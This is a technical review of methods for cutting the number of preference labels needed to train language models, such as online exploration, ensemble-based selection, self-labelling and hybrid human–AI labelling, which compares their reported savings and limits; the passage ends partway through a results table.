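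The aim of ranking every pair correctly may not suit policy training. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, half of the new rule's 200 labels go to a pair on which people choose the better response only 52.5% of the time. A policy that got this pair wrong would lose just 0.1 points of reward, and experiments by Melikidze and colleagues suggest that DPO learns little from such narrow gaps. Zhao and Jun tested whether their reward models pick better answers. Each model chose one of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The new rule did better than all five alternatives, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy on the results, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve one.

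## How many labels can online training and exploration save?

In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, a model trained online on fewer than 20,000 selected comparisons matched one trained offline on 200,000. SEA, a system from 2024, reached the same quality as ordinary online training with between a fifth and a half of the labels. Simulated labellers supplied the preferences and judged the results in both experiments. The DeepMind team expects the saving to reach a thousandfold at a million labels, but this projection extends a fitted curve far beyond the data.

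### Four ways to spend labels

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took 202,000 different prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, summarization, maths and science, and used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each labelled prompt received one label from the Gemini-based simulator, and labels arrived in batches of 64.

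In the evaluation, the trained model and the starting model each answer the same 1,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. The simulator estimates the probability that a labeller would prefer the trained model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. An untrained model therefore scores 50%, and a model whose reward was 1 point higher on every prompt would score 73%. When generating responses for labelling, the policy instead samples from the five most probable tokens at each step, so that its answers to the same prompt differ.

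The team compared four versions:

| Version | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for labelling | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous period | Random | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random, from 16 responses | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain, from 16 responses | Every 64 labels |

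The team tuned all four by trial and error. To guard against over-optimization in the offline version, it saved the policy every 160 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the 1,000 prompts reserved for choosing settings.

Another variant, which trained the policy online without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online version in the table. One likely reason is that a reward model lets the policy learn from unlabelled responses. In each online round, the policy trains on 256 pairs, but the labeller has seen only 64 of them.

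### One round of exploration

The exploration version adds an ensemble of 100 members to the reward model. Each member consists of two small networks that take the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response as input. One network keeps its random starting weights while the other is trained on the labels, and the member's reward includes the sum of their outputs. Where there are many labels, the trained networks can compensate for the fixed ones, so the members' rewards become similar, but the random differences remain where labels are scarce. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

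For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and every ensemble member predicts the labeller's choice for all 120 possible pairs. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions, the same rule as in the previous section.

One prompt asked whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative in sentiment. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which gives a labeller almost nothing to choose between. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." This example comes from the ensemble before training, so the disagreement came entirely from random weights. Any network gives nearly the same reward to two responses with nearly the same internal representation. Early in training, the rule therefore mostly avoids near-duplicates. It can't find comparisons that earlier labels left uncertain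 until the ensemble has trained on some labels.

After each batch of 64 labels, the main reward model takes a training step. The ensemble's trainable networks then learn from the same labels, while the large language model beneath them stays frozen. The policy then trains on the main reward model's predictions. Because the ensemble only affects which pairs get labelled, comparing the exploration version with plain online training comes close to isolating the effect of selection. The exploration version's main reward model also has a larger output network, but the team found that a larger network did not help the other versions.

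### How the policy learns from a pair

Suppose the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer response $Y$ to $Y'$ with probability $p$. The policy's update for $Y$ is

$$\Delta\theta=\left(p-\tfrac12+\epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,Y_{<\ell})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,Y_{<\ell})\big].$$

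The number in the first bracket is the training signal, which makes the response more likely when positive and less likely when negative. Asghari and colleagues call the small constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. The second term adds up, token by token, how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the anchor $\pi_{\bar\theta}$. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so $Y'$ gets the same update with $1-p$ in place of $p$.

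For a pair with $p=0.8$, an illustrative nudge of 0.05 changes the signals as follows:

| | No nudge | Nudge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Other response | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 0 | +0.10 |

The nudge matters most when $p$ is close to 0.5. With $p=0.52$, it changes the signals from +0.02 and −0.02 to +0.07 and +0.03. Both signals are then positive, so both responses become more likely.

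Unlike DPO, this update doesn't shrink a pair's weight as the policy learns to rank its two responses correctly. Here $p$ comes from the reward model, so the signal stays at 0.3 however strongly the policy already favours the better response. Something else has to keep the policy from moving too fast.

The anchor does part of this work. After each round, the algorithm updates the anchor's parameters to

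$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1},\qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

If $\eta$ were 0.99, the 69 most recent policies would make up half of the anchor.

The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty, so it heavily penalizes a policy that gives very low probability to a token that is likely under the anchor. Suppose the anchor gives two tokens 50% each and the policy shifts to 1% and 99%. Before multiplication by $\beta$, the penalty is 1.61, compared with 0.64 in the usual direction. As the first token's probability approaches zero, this penalty grows without limit, while the usual one never exceeds 0.69.

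Even with the anchor, the win rate of online training without the nudge rose for a while and then dropped sharply. Keeping an earlier policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the drop, but both gave a lower win rate than training with the nudge.

Asghari and colleagues do not establish why such a small constant prevents the collapse. It is surprising because it is a standard result that adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average if responses come from exactly the policy being trained, since its effects on different responses cancel out. In this experiment, however, the policy samples only from its five most probable tokens, so on average the constant moves probability from the rest of the vocabulary to those five. Lowering a response's probability moves that probability elsewhere, possibly to tokens that make no sense in context, and the constant may prevent this from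 building up over thousands of updates. Experiments described earlier found a similar problem with offline DPO, which can lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

### The measured saving

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took offline training more than 200,000. It reached that rate in about 313 rounds, a tenth of the full run.

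Exploration uses far more computing per label than the offline version, but it needs so many fewer labels that it did not generate more text overall. Each exploration round generates 2,048 responses for 64 labels, or 32 per label, which comes to 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The offline version generates two responses for each label and about two more when it trains the policy on that prompt, which comes to roughly 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels.

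Online training makes scheduling somewhat less flexible. An offline team can send out all 200,000 comparisons at once, but an online team has to wait for the labels on each batch before choosing the next. If people took ten minutes to label 64 pairs, the 313 rounds would mean 52 hours of waiting.

It is harder to determine how much of the saving comes from online training and how much from selection. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each version but state a multiple only for online training and selection combined. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, notes that the periodic and plain online versions improve on offline training but do not match the combined version. Since plain online training already uses fresh responses, selection must account for a substantial part of the result.

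The rest comes only partly from fresh labels. The online versions use the nudge and train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline policy trains on random pairs. They also train on the second set of prompts in each round, which needs no labels. An offline version with a fixed reward model could in principle do these things too, and perhaps close some of the gap without new labels.

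The tenfold saving appears at 20,000 labels, which is too early for the periodic version to show much benefit. It collects its first 25,600 labels from the starting model, so until then its data is the same as the offline version's. The earlier experiments on refresh intervals suggest that much shorter periods would work better, since refreshing the responses every ten updates did almost as well as refreshing them at every update.

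### SEA and the effect of exploration alone

Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, had already compared exploration with plain online training. They used their system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied up to 50,000 labels, each marking the higher-scoring summary as preferred. The team ran each experiment three times.

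SEA's policy generates 20 summaries for each prompt, and an ensemble of 20 small networks, built on a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter model, scores them. SEA picks the first summary by Thompson sampling, so that summary is probably good. It then pairs this summary with the one for which the ensemble's prediction of the labeller's choice is least certain. The DeepMind rule does not favour good responses, so it may choose two poor ones if the comparison between them is uncertain.

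SEA also trains the policy on some labels it produces itself. After the first 1,000 samples, a randomly chosen member of the ensemble labels about 30% of the pairs, and the outside reward model labels the rest. The ensemble trains only on the outside labels, so that it doesn't reinforce its own labeling errors.

Plain online DPO needed two to five times as many labels as SEA to reach the same win rate. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged the summaries against the dataset's reference summaries. SEA beat offline and plain online training at all three model sizes. It also did so with two other training losses, IPO and SLiC, although its advantage was larger with DPO.

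Part of the saving comes from labels the ensemble produces itself. If they were as useful as outside labels, SEA would need only 70% as many outside labels for the same number of training pairs, a reduction by a factor of 1.4 even with random selection. In tests with the smallest model, active selection alone improved on plain online training, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the results further.

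Liu and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the one the DeepMind team later used. It picks the pair of responses whose reward difference varies most across the ensemble, while the DeepMind rule uses the variance in choice probability. Liu's variance rule trained better policies than using Thompson sampling for both responses, but SEA's rule, which combines the two, did best. The DeepMind experiment did not include SEA's rule, so a better selection rule might save more labels than it found.

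The ranking changed when the team judged the responses shown to labellers during training instead of the final policy. Thompson sampling for both responses did best on this measure because it tends to choose good answers, and choosing responses by uncertainty alone did worst. The measure matters most when the labellers are a product's live users.

Both projects build on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which used some of the same ideas to train a reward model. Its best method represented uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, the kind of model behind the later DeepMind ensemble, and chose both responses by Thompson sampling. This method reached high performance with far fewer queries, but the policy that wrote the responses never changed. When Liu and colleagues tested a similar design, it stopped improving once its ensemble had converged,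 which suggests that choosing good comparisons is of limited use if the policy never learns to write better responses.

### Does SEA's saving hold up on newer models?

Singhal and colleagues later used SEA as a baseline for AERO, their method for deciding which comparisons need an outside label. They trained three newer models on general requests from UltraFeedback, using labels from a reward model. A language model judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for response length. The table shows online DPO's best result on each model and the earliest saved version of SEA that matched it.

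| Model | Best online DPO score | Labels | SEA score | Labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.85% | 64,000 | 13.34% | 27,300 | 2.3 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.16% | 38,400 | 10.28% | 9,300 | 4.1 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.47% | 38,400 | 40.56% | 9,300 | 4.1 times |

These savings fall within the range that Liu and colleagues reported, even though the models, task and judge are different. The result is encouraging because the judge did not supply the training labels. But each score comes from a single run, and the differences in two of the rows are tiny. On Llama-3.2-1B, online DPO's score fell from 10.16% to 8.81% between 38,400 and 64,000 labels, so chance variation between runs could change the estimated savings considerably. The label counts are also approximate because the team saved only three versions of each model for this test.

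Other forms of exploration were less dependable in SEA's own experiments. The entropy-and-margin rule from the previous section saved many labels on the 1-billion-parameter model but almost none on the largest one. The exploration bonus XPO helped slightly on the smallest model but fell behind plain online training on the larger ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini, a less predictable labeller, plain online training overtook the entropy-and-margin rule, while XPO did better than before. SEA remained the most efficient method, but its advantage is little evidence about active selection in general.

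SEA's results allow a rough guess at how the DeepMind saving divides between exploration and the other changes in online training. If exploration also reduced the labels needed there by a factor of two to five, the other changes would account for the remaining factor of five to two, making the two contributions similar in size. This guess could easily be wrong, because the systems differ in how they learn from each label as well as in how they choose it.

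### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. For example, ten times as many labels reduce the losses by about a fifth if $b=0.1$ and by more than a third if $b=0.2$.

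The team fitted separate curves to offline training and exploration. Setting their win rates equal gives the number of offline labels $m$ that would match $n$ labels with exploration:

$$m=a_{\mathrm{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\mathrm{exp}}}\right)^{k},\qquad k=\frac{b_{\mathrm{exp}}}{b_{\mathrm{off}}}.$$

The saving $m/n$ therefore grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}$. Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies $n$ by 50, while the saving is supposed to grow from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, or by a factor of 100. This requires

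$$k=1+\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 50}\approx 2.2.$$

In other words, the exponent for exploration has to be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline training, and the ratio has to stay the same well beyond the data. Taken literally, the curves imply these savings:

| Labels with exploration | Equivalent offline labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 2,800 | None |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10-fold |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150-fold |
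| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |

Only the tenfold saving comes from a direct comparison, because the experiment has just 200,000 training prompts and there are no offline results beyond that row. The projection extends the exploration curve by a factor of five, from 200,000 labels to a million, but it extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The first row comes from the same round figures, so it isn't a measured break-even point. It does show that the saving depends on the number of labels, and a team with only a few thousand could save much less than tenfold.

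A small error in the offline exponent has a large effect over such a distance. Suppose both methods reach a 70% win rate at the point where they match, with illustrative exponents of 0.10 for offline training and 0.22 for exploration, which roughly reproduce the thousandfold saving. If the offline exponent were really 0.12, the saving at a million labels would be about 260-fold, and if it were 0.08, about 9,400-fold. These cases would be hard to tell apart from the data. At 20,000 labels, the predicted win rates are 62.2% for an offline exponent of 0.10 and 60.5% for 0.12, while the standard error of a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts can be as high as 1.6 points.

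The shape of the curve is also an assumption. It approaches a 100% win rate, but the real limit is probably lower because some prompts have a short correct answer that both models will give. If one prompt in five is like this, the win rate can't exceed 90%. A fixed multiple of 1,000 also requires both methods to keep improving at steady rates. If exploration levels off first, it will save fewer labels than projected. If offline training levels off first, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the saving would have no upper limit. Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) as evidence that existing methods gain little from much larger preference datasets.

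Prompts would also run short. The experiment used one label per prompt, so a million labels would need five times as many prompts, or repeated labels on the same ones. At one label per prompt, the billion offline labels would need 5,000 times as many prompts as the experiment did.

### One simulator as labeller and judge

Asghari and colleagues measured the tenfold saving using a simulator instead of human labelers. They chose a simulator built on a much larger model than the 9-billion-parameter policy. They reasoned that its preferences would be too complex for the policy's own reward model to copy exactly, as human preferences may be.

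The simulator is still easier to learn from than a group of people. Its choices are random, but they exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model uses, and all its labels reflect one set of preferences. Real labellers disagree, and they may find a comparison difficult for reasons that an ensemble can't detect, such as having to check a long calculation. An algorithm that seeks out uncertain comparisons could send them a disproportionate share of these difficult ones.

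The simulator used in training also judged the results. If it overrates confident or lengthy answers, a policy that learns this faster gets a higher win rate, even if people would not like its answers any better. All four versions were trained with the same simulator, so the comparison fairly measures how quickly each learned to produce answers that the simulator rates highly. An independent judge could have tested how much of that progress came from better answers, as AlpacaEval did for SEA.

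The paper gives one example where the improvement is easy to check. A man walks at 10 km/h, but at 14 km/h he would have covered 20 km more in the same time, and the question is how far he walked. The model trained with exploration correctly answered 50 km. The offline model set up the right equations but subtracted incorrectly and got 33.3 km. The researchers chose simple, extreme examples, so this one doesn't show that exploration improved mathematical accuracy in general.

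The experiment would be difficult to reproduce. The prompts and the simulator are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues do not give values for the nudge, the anchor's averaging rate or the KL penalty. They write that they intend "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". Singhal and colleagues cite the paper but do not test its algorithm. The Weekly Salt finds the evidence convincing within the simulator, but less convincing for real annotators, other kinds of prompts or stronger starting models.

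The algorithm may also use more labels than it needs. It collects one label for every prompt in a batch, even if the ensemble's predictions agree for all 120 pairs of responses. Asghari and colleagues suggest choosing prompts as well as responses in future work.

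## Can a learned model label the easy comparisons itself?

A reward model can label some comparisons in place of the outside labeller, and several methods request outside labels only where the model appears uncertain. AERO matched SEA on an 8-billion-parameter model with a third fewer outside labels. RLTHF uses GPT-4o to label a stored dataset and sends only 6% to 7% of the pairs to people. Neither experiment collected new human judgements. The main risk is that the model mislabels a pair with high confidence, because a method that selects uncertain pairs is unlikely to send that pair to a person.

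### How AERO divides a batch

AERO takes 128 prompts at a time. The policy writes 20 responses to each, and each of the 20 small networks in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. Vote entropy measures how widely the votes are spread:

$$\mathrm{VE}(x)=-\sum_j \hat p_j\log\hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. A unanimous vote gives 0. With ten networks, a 9-1 split gives $-0.9\log 0.9-0.1\log 0.1=0.325$, and a 5-5 split gives 0.693. A 4-3-3 split over three responses gives 1.089.

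An automatic threshold then separates the prompts that need outside labels from those that the ensemble will label. Singhal and colleagues use Otsu's method, which engineers developed to separate light from dark areas in images. It sorts the scores, tries every place to cut the list in two, and keeps the cut with the largest value of

$$w_0\,w_1\,(u_0-u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts on each side and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. For four prompts with entropies of 0, 0.325, 0.693 and 1.089, the three possible cuts give 0.093, 0.133 and 0.105. The middle cut wins, so the prompts with 5-5 and 4-3-3 votes go to the outside labeller, and the ensemble labels the other two.

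This threshold is relative to the batch, so AERO sends out some prompts even if the ensemble's uncertainty is fairly low for all of them, and labels some itself even if the uncertainty is high for all of them. In the main experiment, the share sent out ranged from 19% to 66% across batches.

For prompts it sends out for labelling, AERO pairs a probable favourite with the opponent whose result against it is least certain, much as SEA does. For the other prompts, it picks the pair whose average predicted preference is furthest from 50% and labels the predicted winner as preferred.

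The filter for near-even pairs calculates the entropy of each network's predicted preference and discards a pair if the average is above 0.6. The two poems in the earlier example of ensemble disagreement average 0.693, so the filter discards them. It keeps the medical answers, which average only 0.41 because each network predicts a fairly strong preference, even though the networks disagree about which answer is better.

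As in SEA, the policy trains on all the labels, but the ensemble trains only on the outside labels. The ensemble's votes are unreliable before it has trained, so AERO gets outside labels for every prompt in the first eight batches, 1,024 labels in total.

### What AERO saved

The results come from the same experiment as the earlier comparison of SEA with online DPO on newer models. A reward model provided the outside labels, and GPT-4 Turbo was the AlpacaEval 2 judge. The table gives each method's final win rate, with the number of outside labels in brackets.

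| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71% | 40.47% (38,400) | 44.36% (27,300) | 44.39% (18,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.14% | 12.85% (64,000) | 14.23% (45,300) | 15.32% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.06% | 8.81% (64,000) | 11.54% (45,300) | 11.71% (27,300) |

The Llama-3-8B results come from a single run of each method, so the tie between AERO and SEA could be due to chance. On the two smaller models, the SEA and AERO figures are averages over three runs. AERO leads on Qwen by about two and a half standard errors. On Llama-3.2-1B, the difference is well within the margin of error, although AERO used 40% fewer labels than SEA. Singhal and colleagues do not claim that either method is better there.

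The reduction in labels compared with online DPO looks larger at earlier checkpoints. On Llama-3-8B, AERO reached 40.60% with 6,600 labels, slightly above the final score of online DPO, which used almost six times as many. SEA improved nearly as quickly, as the earlier comparison showed.

Results on a different benchmark, Arena-Hard, show no clear benefit from any of the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for style, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0 before training, 17.2 after AERO and 17.7 after online DPO. These differences are within the margin of error.

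AERO also needs more computing. Over three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, it used about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, mostly because it generates ten times as many responses. But it used 110,000 fewer labels, or about 1,200 fewer for each extra GPU-hour. If people were paid to label the comparisons, this would save more than the extra computing costs at almost any wage.

### Does it matter which prompts go out?

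To test whether AERO's choice of prompts matters, apart from how many labels it requests, the team replaced vote entropy with a random draw that sent the same average share of prompts for labeling, changing nothing else. AERO had a higher average win rate at every label count the two versions shared, and did better overall in all three paired runs, so the choice of prompts made a difference. The same reward model supplied the labels and judged this test.

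The automatic threshold contributed much less. Always sending out the 46% of prompts with the highest vote entropy, which was AERO's average share, gave practically the same final win rate. Smaller shares did at least as well in single runs:

| Share of prompts sent out | Outside labels | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Automatic (three runs) | 26,900 to 27,600 | 63.8% to 64.6% |
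| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Otsu's method sets the threshold at a statistical gap between scores, ignoring what a label costs and how much it would help. In this experiment, that seems to have led to more than twice as many paid labels as necessary. But finding a better share takes several training runs, each with its own labels, so a team that can do only one run might still prefer the automatic threshold.

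### Starting from a small set of labels

Other methods collect a small set of labels once, then use the policy to label its own responses. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) first trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs. The model then generates two responses to each new prompt, and the one with the higher implicit DPO reward is labelled as preferred. The model trains on these labels, and the process repeats with more prompts, for a total of 58,000 over three rounds.

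The 2,000 pairs are 3.3% of the roughly 60,000 in UltraFeedback. The paper describes them as human-annotated, but GPT-4 scored that dataset. GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval 2, where the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 9.03% after training on the 2,000 pairs to 15.39% after the three rounds. Zephyr, which was trained offline from the same base model on the full dataset, scored 11.75%.

The other 58,000 labels may still have been useful. The self-labelled pairs contained fresh responses from the current model, whereas Zephyr used stored ones, and earlier experiments show how much that can matter. A fairer test would use GPT-4 labels for the same fresh responses, but the paper doesn't report one. It does compare the model's own labels with those of PairRM, a public reward model, on fresh responses, and training with PairRM's labels gave 11.87%. Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM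 became less reliable as the responses changed, while the model's own judgement changed with them.

The length-controlled score also stopped improving early, falling from 16.23% after two rounds to 15.39% after three, while the uncorrected win rate kept rising. Part of what the model learned from its own labels was to write longer responses, which grew from an average of 901 characters before preference training to 2,749 after the second round.

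AERO builds its ensemble on the pretrained encoder of PairRM, which had learned from about 500,000 comparisons, including those in UltraFeedback. AERO's label budget doesn't count these comparisons, even though its training prompts also come from UltraFeedback. The comparison with SEA is still fair because SEA's ensemble uses the same encoder, but online DPO didn't have this advantage.

An even smaller set of labels can teach a model to act as a judge. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show the model two responses marked A and B and read the probability it gives to each letter. They train the policy to match that probability instead of treating the preferred response as certainly better, so a 55% preference leads to a smaller change than a 95% one. With 2% of the human labels, their 1.1-billion-parameter model chose the same response as people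 57% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data (1,525 labelled comparisons) and 62% of the time on Reddit summaries (1,850).

Despite this low accuracy, the policies scored about as well as those trained with a judge that had learned from all the human labels, at 0.955 compared with 0.958 for helpfulness and 3.01 compared with 2.97 for summaries. Reward models trained on human preferences gave these scores. The result may be partly because the model can label an unlimited number of pairs. If errors are independent, 100 labels with 57% accuracy contain 14 more right answers than wrong ones, and 100 labels with 70% accuracy contain 40 more. About three times as many of the less accurate labels would then have the same effect on training. But this reasoning fails if the errors all favour the same kind of response, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their judge favours longer responses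 and that the policy's responses grew longer.

*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) sometimes appears alongside these methods, but it starts from a complete preference dataset rather than a small set of labels, and mixes in some pairs that the policy has labelled itself. With Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 39.1% of the time after ordinary DPO and 50.4% of the time after adding self-labelled fresh responses. When the policy instead relabelled stored responses, the figure was 36.4%. The same relabelling helped a smaller model, Phi-3, but less than fresh responses did. The results are stronger evidence that fresh responses help than that self-labelling saves labels, since the method still needs the whole dataset.

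### Sharing the work between people and an AI judge

A team that can afford some human labels has to decide which pairs people should label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o label a stored set of response pairs, trains a reward model on those labels, and then looks for labels the reward model failed to fit. Suppose GPT-4o preferred response A to response B. If the reward model scores A well above B, the method accepts the label. If it scores B far above A, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label the pairs on which the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o less strongly.

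The method repeats these steps with the corrected labels, working on a random quarter of the dataset. People label about 1% of the full dataset in each round. The next training set includes each human label four times and leaves out GPT-4o's more doubtful labels. In a test on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, the reward model was 75.7% accurate with no human labels and 75.8% accurate after five rounds of human labels without the repetition or filtering. With both changes, accuracy was 87.7%. Without them, the much larger number of machine labels outweighed the human ones.

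In the main experiment, human labels on 6% of this dataset (about 9,700 pairs) raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, human labels on 7% (about 6,500 pairs) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then labeled the full datasets with the resulting reward models and used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the relabeled data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO.

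| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus people on selected pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last row shows why the saving is hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues considered many of the original human labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the helpfulness and harmlessness labels and 20% of the summary labels. They then used the corrected labels both in place of new human annotations in RLTHF and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

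RLTHF therefore used about 9,700 labels that a reward model had cleaned with the help of all 161,000. A team that bought only 9,700 labels would not have that model, so its labels would contain more mistakes, perhaps especially on the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The method would repeat each mistake four times. Corrected labels are also easier to predict than real judgements, because they follow patterns that a reward model can learn. Xu and colleagues reply that people with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes. That may be true, but the experiment does not test it. The saving of more than 90% is best read as what might be possible with careful, consistent labellers.

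### Mistakes that look certain

The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, especially if they share a network, as AERO's share the PairRM encoder. If all 20 overrate long answers, they vote unanimously for the longest response, so the vote entropy is 0 and the ensemble labels the prompt itself. Training on these labels pushes the policy toward longer responses, which then appear in later batches. This can lead to over-optimization that the ensemble's uncertainty can't detect.

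In AERO, the ensemble's confident labels were often wrong by the outside labeller's standard. In a separate run of 100 batches, the team asked the outside labeller about every pair that the ensemble had labelled, without using the answers for training. The two agreed on 4,876 of 6,381 pairs, or 76.4%, even though the pairs came from the prompts with the least disagreement within the ensemble and were its most confident pair for each prompt. The ensemble might have become more accurate later in a full run of 500 batches.

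Excluding these labels from the ensemble's training data stops it from learning its own mistakes, but the policy still learns from the labels. The ensemble can correct a shared error only if outside labels on other prompts reveal it. Those labels might well reveal a bias toward long answers, but they might not reveal an error confined to one subject on which the votes are always unanimous. The filter for ties does not help, because it removes only pairs with predictions close to 50%.

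The safeguards in the self-labelling methods also miss labels that are confident but wrong. Kim and colleagues take the 10% of pairs in which the model is least confident and train on them as if the label had a 90% chance of being right. To make this check more independent, they estimate confidence using an exaggerated version of the model's recent changes. The step raised the length-controlled score from 14.41% to 15.39%, but it leaves the confident labels unchanged. Zhai and colleagues use probabilities, which also soften only uncertain judgements. SAIL keeps the share of self-labelled fresh responses at 30% or less because a larger share could make training unstable. The stored labels then limit the damage from a shared error but don't show where it is.

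RLTHF can find isolated mistakes by GPT-4o because they conflict with the pattern in its other labels. If a mistake is consistent, the reward model learns it as part of that pattern. Its scores then match GPT-4o's label, and RLTHF places the pair among those that need no human attention. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues show people a small sample of the confident labels before the first round. The sample is fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or at most 161 for the helpfulness and harmlessness data. If people would normally reject 10% of such labels, they would reject about 16 in the sample, give or take 4. A consistent error affecting another 2% would add about three rejections, too few to notice. The check can therefore reveal that GPT-4o is labeling by the wrong criteria overall, but not that it has a narrower bias.

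A more reliable safeguard would be to keep sending some confident comparisons, chosen at random, to the outside labeller and to train the reward model on the answers. AERO does not do this, which is part of how it saves labels. Its ensemble labels about 33,000 pairs in a full run with Llama-3.2-1B. Sending out 5% of them would add about 1,700 labels to the 27,300 it already uses, and an error affecting 2% of the pairs would appear about 33 times in that sample. SEA already does something similar. It decides at random which prompts its ensemble will label, so prompts with unanimous votes still reach the outside labeller, although SEA compares its chosen response with the opponent for which the outcome is least certain.

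## When does active selection fail to beat random choice?

In the most direct test, from 2026, a rule that selected pairs by the policy's own uncertainty and reward margins gave a higher win rate than random choice in only 10 of 27 settings. Reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels and judged the results. The rule also made each round of training about 20 times slower, which matters when labels are almost free but not when experts provide them. Rules based on disagreement between reward models have done better, so this result does not contradict the large savings in other experiments.

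### One rule, four models and six labellers

Oh and colleagues used four open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in a dataset, then trained it with online DPO for 625 steps on 10,000 labelled pairs. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback. In most settings, they ran each method with three random seeds.

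The two methods differed only in how they chose pairs. One chose at random, and the other adapted the two-stage entropy-and-margin rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. This was the only active rule tested, which the team lists as a limitation.

Three of the labellers were reward models: DeBERTa, which is small and weak; Beaver, which specializes in safety; and Skywork, the strongest of the three. The other three were GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. In each setting, the model that supplied the labels also judged how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the fine-tuned starting model. As a separate check, the team measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

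### What the full results show

The table gives ten of the 27 settings, including the best and worst results for selection. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Task | Labeller and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
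| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
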